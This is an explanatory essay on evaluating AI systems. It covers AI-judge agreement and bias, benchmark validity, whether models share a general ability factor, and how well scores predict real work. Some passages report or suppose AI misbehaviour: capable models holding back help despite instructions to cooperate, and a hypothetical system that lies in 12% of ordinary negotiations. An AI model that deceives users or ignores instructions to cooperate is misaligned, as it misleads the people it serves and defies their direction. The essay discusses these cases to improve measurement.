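Suppose two judges each pass 72 of the same 100 conversations and agree on 80. If they judged independently, they would both pass about 52 (0.72 × 0.72) and both fail about 8 (0.28 × 0.28), so chance agreement is about 60%. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. This means the judges' agreement is halfway between chance and perfect, which many researchers would call moderate.

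Now suppose that each judge passes 90 conversations and they still agree on 80. Chance agreement is 82%, and kappa falls to −0.11. The two judges never agree on a failure, so their verdicts are useless for finding bad conversations, even though their raw agreement is still 80%.

In HICO-Bench, two AI judges agreed on 90% of their decisions about whether the conversation supported the plan, with a kappa of 0.78. That is good agreement, but judges that share a bias, such as overrating long answers, can agree closely and still give wrong scores. In a small pilot, human experts agreed with the main AI judge on only 82% of cases.

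A tester can look for shared biases by editing conversations. If adding polite filler to a set of conversations raises their average rating from 6.8 to 7.6, a talkative model's lead of 0.8 may be due to length alone. Adding compliments can reveal a bias towards flattery in the same way. To check for self-preference, the tester can have judges from several developers rate the same conversations and see whether each favours its own developer's model. It also helps to test judges on cases where the truth is known. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) does this by having AI judges identify the human in 557 pairs of conversations from a three-player Turing test.

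### Whether a system can't or won't

Even with perfect raters, a low social score may mean that the system lacks the skill or that it has the skill and does not use it. When two SOTOPIA characters disagreed about what music to play, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each choose a few songs, while people held out for their own choice and got higher goal scores. GPT-4 may have been a weaker negotiator, or its training may have made it more accommodating, which many users would prefer.

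An agent's failure to move the cup from the edge of the table is ambiguous in the same way. The agent may not have noticed the cup, may be unable to pick it up, or may have no tendency to prevent accidents. To separate these explanations, the tester can first observe what the agent does unprompted, then ask it whether anything in the room looks unsafe, and finally tell it to move the cup. The unprompted trial has to come first because the question reveals that there is a danger.

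*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) applied a similar idea to groups of models in a task where models lost nothing by helping each other. Some capable models held back help despite instructions to cooperate. A tiny reward for helping improved the models that understood the task but did not cooperate, while explicit step-by-step rules improved those that had trouble carrying it out. Changing the reward and the instructions separately therefore shows whether a model is failing to cooperate or having trouble with the task itself.

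Persuasion and deception make the distinction more important. DeepMind lists both as social skills, the Concordia contest rewards persuasion, and Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a demanding measure of the ability to deceive. These abilities are worth including for good reasons. A doctor may need to persuade a patient to take a medicine, a negotiator must not reveal the highest price a client will pay, and anyone planning a surprise party has to mislead a friend. Regulators also need to know how well a system could manipulate people. Riemer and colleagues make a similar case for measuring adaptation, because a system that adapts well to a predictable partner can also exploit that partner.

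If testers include skill at deception in a total score, a model that refuses to deceive anyone loses points for refusing. It would be better to report this skill separately, alongside how often the system uses it. Suppose that System A succeeds in 80% of games that require bluffing but lies in 1% of ordinary negotiations, while System B succeeds in 30% and lies in 12%. A is the more skilled deceiver, but a customer should worry more about B in ordinary use.

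## Checking whether a score measures general intelligence

A system that wins 80% of its bluffing games is good at those games. To call it a skilled deceiver, a tester needs evidence that it would also do well in other games and with other partners. Collecting this kind of evidence is called validation, and scores for reasoning, memory and general intelligence need it too.

Psychologists developed the method for constructs such as personality. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that testers work out what else should be true if a test works, then check whether it is. Scores on an anxiety test, for example, should rise before an exam and agree with other signs of anxiety. Samuel Messick later argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. An arithmetic test that works well for sorting pupils into classes may be a poor way to hire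 accountants.

For AI systems, five checks cover most of this ground:

| Check | What the tester asks | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Do the tasks include every important part of the ability, and little else? | A "memory" test asks only for facts from the training data |
| Stability | Does the score survive new wording or a new answer format? | Two models change places when the answer choices disappear |
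| Agreement | Do tests of the same ability rank systems alike? | Two reasoning tests have almost no correlation |
| Separation | Do tests of different abilities rank systems differently? | A test of social bias ranks models as reasoning tests do |
| Prediction | Does the score forecast results outside the test? | Two models tie on the test but differ widely at work |

### What benchmark builders check

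Most benchmark builders skip some of these checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 papers that introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially changed one. A keyword search of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, up to 2024, left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522, from which a team of 29 experts chose and reviewed the final 445.

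| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Offered some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with similar ones | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used margins of error or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions covered abilities whose meaning researchers dispute. The 53.4% is also a lenient count, because it includes papers that only argued that their design reflected what users want. The percentages are approximate, since pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.5). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

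Bean and colleagues give an example of poor coverage. The AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

They also apply Messick's point to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They accept it as a generally valid test of school mathematics, but models did noticeably worse on similar new questions, probably because of contamination. Treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning needs more support, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

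### Stability

A score that changes with the format of the question cannot be a good measure of anything broader. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave models 200 pattern puzzles in text, once with eight answer choices and once without:

| Model | With choices | Without choices |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
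| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |

GPT-5 ranked last of the three models with answer choices and first without them. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so GPT-5's gain could be due to chance, but Claude's drop of 17.5 points is too large for that. A conclusion about which model reasons best based on only one format would have been wrong, or at least limited to that format.

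Testing models on new tasks is a stricter check than changing the format of old ones. Mercor, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, compares scores on OpenAI's public GDPval tasks with scores on its own extended version. Claude Fable 5 fell from 78.6% to 65.3%, while Grok 4.6 fell from 86.0% to 61.8%. Of the five models at the top of Mercor's ranking, Fable 5 had the lowest score on the public tasks and the highest on the extended ones. Harder tasks could explain why every score fell, but they less easily explain why the order changed. The order may have changed because some models were trained on the public tasks or close imitations. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are not enough, so an independent replication would be useful.

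### Agreement and separation

Agreement between two tests can come from a shared ability or from a shared format. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske suggested measuring several abilities with several methods to tell these apart. With invented correlations, the two possibilities look like this:

| Pair of tests | If ability matters more | If format matters more |
|---|---|---|
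| Two reasoning tests in different formats | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A reasoning test and a knowledge test in the same format | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this idea to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, and their results look more like the second column. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared ability did. When they divided the tests into those marked by an AI judge and all others, sharing an ability no longer predicted agreement. This comparison doesn't fully separate format from subject, because the judged tests included many about refusing harmful requests.

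Reasoning and knowledge tests also failed the separation check. Desai and colleagues tried to predict whether a model would answer individual questions correctly, using either one ability score for a pair of tests or a separate score for each test. Separate scores improved the predictions slightly less when a reasoning test was paired with a knowledge test than when two reasoning tests were paired. A "knowledge" score therefore added almost no information about a model beyond its "reasoning" score.

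A test can measure something other than what its name suggests. BBQ, a popular test of social bias, includes questions such as who is strong, Maria or John, when the passage says only that both go to the gym. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests.

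These results are a problem for anyone who wants to publish a separate reasoning score, but they are roughly what we would expect if a single general ability drives performance on all the tests. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of such an ability, and they recommend doing so in future work.

### Whether AI systems have a g factor

Early studies that looked for a *g* factor across large groups of models disagreed. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and basic language modelling (predicting text). Together they explained 82% of the variation in scores. The factor model fitted poorly, as the researchers expected with so few language models. The three factors also correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, so a weaker general factor could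 still underlie them.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. A general factor explained 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people. The structure they first proposed, a general factor above four broad abilities from CHC theory, did not fit the data. Beyond the general factor, they found only one group of related tests, which covered knowledge and reading.

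Part of the difference from people comes from the tests themselves. Half of the 12 tests had more than 300 questions, and longer tests give more precise scores, which raises correlations. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. The set was also narrower than a full human intelligence test because it didn't cover spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac therefore called their factor "artificial general ability" instead of intelligence, and left open whether the models had mainly acquired knowledge.

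Newer analyses also find one large factor. Haznitrama and colleagues report one across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that a single component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. The percentages from these studies aren't directly comparable, because the statistical methods differ and one factor can more easily explain scores on five similar benchmarks than on 27 varied tasks.

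Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to specialise. It has since explained 64% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks, down from a peak of 92%. But the 64% figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm the change.

Krakauer also removed the general component and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The method produces much the same result by itself, so the negative average is weak evidence that models trade one skill for another. When five tests contribute almost equally to a component, removing it makes the remainders of each model's five scores add up to about zero. If one remainder is high, the others must be low on average, and the expected correlation is −1/4. The tests that stayed positively correlated, such as advanced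 mathematics and advanced science, are more informative than the negative average.

### Size, release date and related models

A single factor in scores across models need not come from a general ability inside each model. Suppose two tests have nothing in common except that bigger models do better on both, and each test has a correlation of 0.7 with model size. The tests will then have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with each other. Release date can have the same effect, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Shared training data can too, since developers collect much of the same text from the internet and tune their models for the same well-known benchmarks.

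Researchers can remove some of these influences from the scores. Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time from each score, and the share explained by one component fell from 90% to 77%. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed 19 puzzle types on a public leaderboard. Removing the effect of model size cut the average correlation between them from 0.64 to 0.48. Size and date therefore explain some of the pattern, but much of it remains. Neither adjustment accounts for shared training data, which is much harder to measure.

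The number of factors can also depend on how the analyst scales the scores. In Kearns's simplest analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the puzzle types shared. A second analysis adjusted for model size and treated gains near 0% or 100% as larger than equal gains in the middle, so rising from 89% to 99% counted as a bigger step than rising from 50% to 60%. This analysis found two main factors, which explained 41% and 36%. Kearns attributes the original big factor to model size, but using the new scale without adjusting for size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the change of scale seems to have mattered more.

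A general factor can be real even if it correlates with model size. If extra parameters make a model better at mathematics, reading and planning, then size is a cause of general ability. Kearns's worry is more practical, that a factor which mostly tracks size adds little information beyond the parameter count. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the correlation between size and the general factor was 0.54, so size alone would explain only about 29% of the variance in general ability.

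Related models create a different problem because they are not independent observations. Suppose a study tests 60 models, consisting of 20 slightly altered copies of each of three originals. If the three originals rank in a random order on each of two unrelated tests, the two orders will match one time in six. When they match, the 60 models' scores will show a strong correlation that looks too consistent to be chance, even though there are effectively only three observations.

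Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates in several steps, comparing both results and names. That left 591 models, and larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 gave similar results. The filter is sensible but imperfect, since two models with very different names can come from the same original. Desai and colleagues instead kept related models but resampled whole families when they calculated their margins of error, so the margins better reflect how much evidence they had.

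### When the same score means different things

Even a well-supported general factor among AI systems would not justify putting them on a human scale. For that, the test also needs measurement invariance: a person and a system with the same level of ability must have the same chance of getting each item right. Here is an invented memory test that lacks it:

| Items | Person | AI system |
|---|---|---|
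| Repeating 20 digits, out of 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Searching pictured boxes without reopening empty ones, out of 10 | 9 | 1 |
| **Total** | **11** | **11** |

The person and the system have the same total score, but this is poor evidence that their memories are equally good. Doubling the number of digit items would make the system look much better, while doubling the number of box items would favour the person. If the test had measurement invariance, changing the mix of items would affect both scores about equally.

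Haznitrama and colleagues tested people and models on a box-searching task. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember their own moves and 0.98 when they could see a record of them, so they lost most of their points by forgetting. The models always had the full record, yet GPT-5 scored 0.63 on one version that showed the boxes only as pictures. It scored 0.99 when the researchers added text describing the same information.

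They conclude that people have trouble remembering information, while models have trouble using information they already have. GPT-5's gain might also mean that it had trouble reading the pictures. Either way, a person with a middling score would need a notepad, while a model with the same score would need a written description.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) discuss a broader version of this mistake, which they call the "ascription fallacy": assuming that a system which produces human-like results must work as people do. Their main example is Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million decisions from psychology experiments. On one standard decision task, models without that training came close to Centaur's accuracy once they had information about the task. Accurate prediction of human choices is therefore weak evidence that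 Centaur thinks like a person.

An AI system can have a real skill even if its mechanism differs from the human one, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. But, as with IQ scores, having the skill does not mean that the system also has the other abilities that usually go with it in people.

### Predicting real work

Epoch AI offers a useful test of whether a score predicts performance on real work, because it maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index and also tests models on its own staff's work. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and Epoch judges the results by the standards it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the first round in October. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. They were also close on the index, so the index was a good guide in this round.

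In November, the index was a poor guide to the quality of the models' work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on it, but when Hong graded their work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. An Epoch manager who had used the index to choose between them could have ended up with clearly worse work.

This comparison covers only two models and one employer, so it doesn't show that the index is a bad predictor in general. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are 40 points apart on the index, and nobody would expect GPT-4 to do the better work. Predicting which of two leading models will do better work is much harder, because their totals are close and their strengths differ. A fuller study would test perhaps 30 models of varying ability and check whether the index predicts the quality of their work better than a simple measure such as release date.

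The check would also need to cover more than one kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as law, biology and chip design, but rated it poorly at software engineering. An index that predicted Epoch's results perfectly would therefore have been wrong about the GDPx results.

Success rates vary across tests even more than the order does. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 equalled or beat a paid professional on 15.8% of freelance projects, which include architecture, animation and audio work. The same model scored 78.6% on the public GDPval tasks. Both tests are meant to represent economically valuable work, but a buyer who saw only one score would have a very different idea of what the model could do from a buyer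 who saw only the other.

### Arguments against measuring intelligence

Some researchers think that better validation cannot fix a test of general ability. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues made this case in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, and eventually finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a general benchmark, like the museum, must be a finite collection that particular people chose for particular reasons, and that a higher score shows progress only on that collection.

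In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) object to using intelligence as a target. They separate three assumptions: that a good system should do many kinds of task, that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property that explains success. They keep only the first, which they call *generality* and define as a model's average performance over the tasks in its environment. As evidence against intelligence tests, they show that models with higher scores on the ARC puzzles do not always rank higher on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer.

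The LMArena comparison is weak evidence, because people may vote for a friendly or well-presented answer over a better-reasoned one. A more basic problem with the definition is that someone still has to decide how common each task is. Suppose model A scores 90% on programming and 50% on law, while model B scores 50% and 80%. If the two kinds are equally common, A leads by 70% to 65%. If three-quarters are law tasks, B leads by 72.5% to 60%. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but choosing one raises the same problem that Raji and colleagues described.

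They add a second measure, based on how widely a model's successes spread across levels of difficulty, with a smaller spread counting as greater generality. But under their formula, a system that solves every task up to difficulty 3 and nothing harder gets a generality of 0.67, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 6 gets only 0.24. The second system can do everything the first can and more, so the formula would need to adjust for capability before anyone could use it to compare models.

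Defenders of ability-based measures reply that a list of task results is not enough. Burnell and colleagues argue that such a list can show that a model failed but not why, and is little help in predicting how it will do on a task nobody has tried. Kearns adds that users want to know whether a system can do mathematics well enough to file their taxes, not how it scores on a particular benchmark, and that combining several flawed tests should give a better estimate than using one.

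Kearns tested this by hiding one of the 19 puzzle types at a time, estimating each model's abilities from the other 18, and predicting how the strongest models would do on the hidden one. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. Some of the gap comes from one puzzle type that size predicted especially badly, but without it the errors are still about 0.89 and 2.35. A rival method that also summarised the other scores had an error of 1.47, which was not statistically significantly different from Kearns's. The result therefore supports estimating abilities in general more than it supports Kearns's own method. The ADeLe ratings, which describe what each question demands, offer similar support because they help predict success on unfamiliar benchmarks.

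This is a good but partial answer to Raji and colleagues' argument. A finite test can't contain every task, but it can support predictions about tasks it leaves out, and testers can find out where those predictions fail. Kearns's hidden puzzles came from the same collection as the visible ones, so success on the hidden ones is little evidence that a system can do Epoch's graphic design work, let alone talk with a grieving customer.

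A tester can use a general ability score without believing in the hidden property that Dhar and colleagues reject, provided that the score predicts something useful. Krakauer distinguishes between treating a general factor as a statistical summary and treating it as a cause. An inflation index, for example, summarises thousands of prices without causing any of them to rise, and a central bank can still use it.
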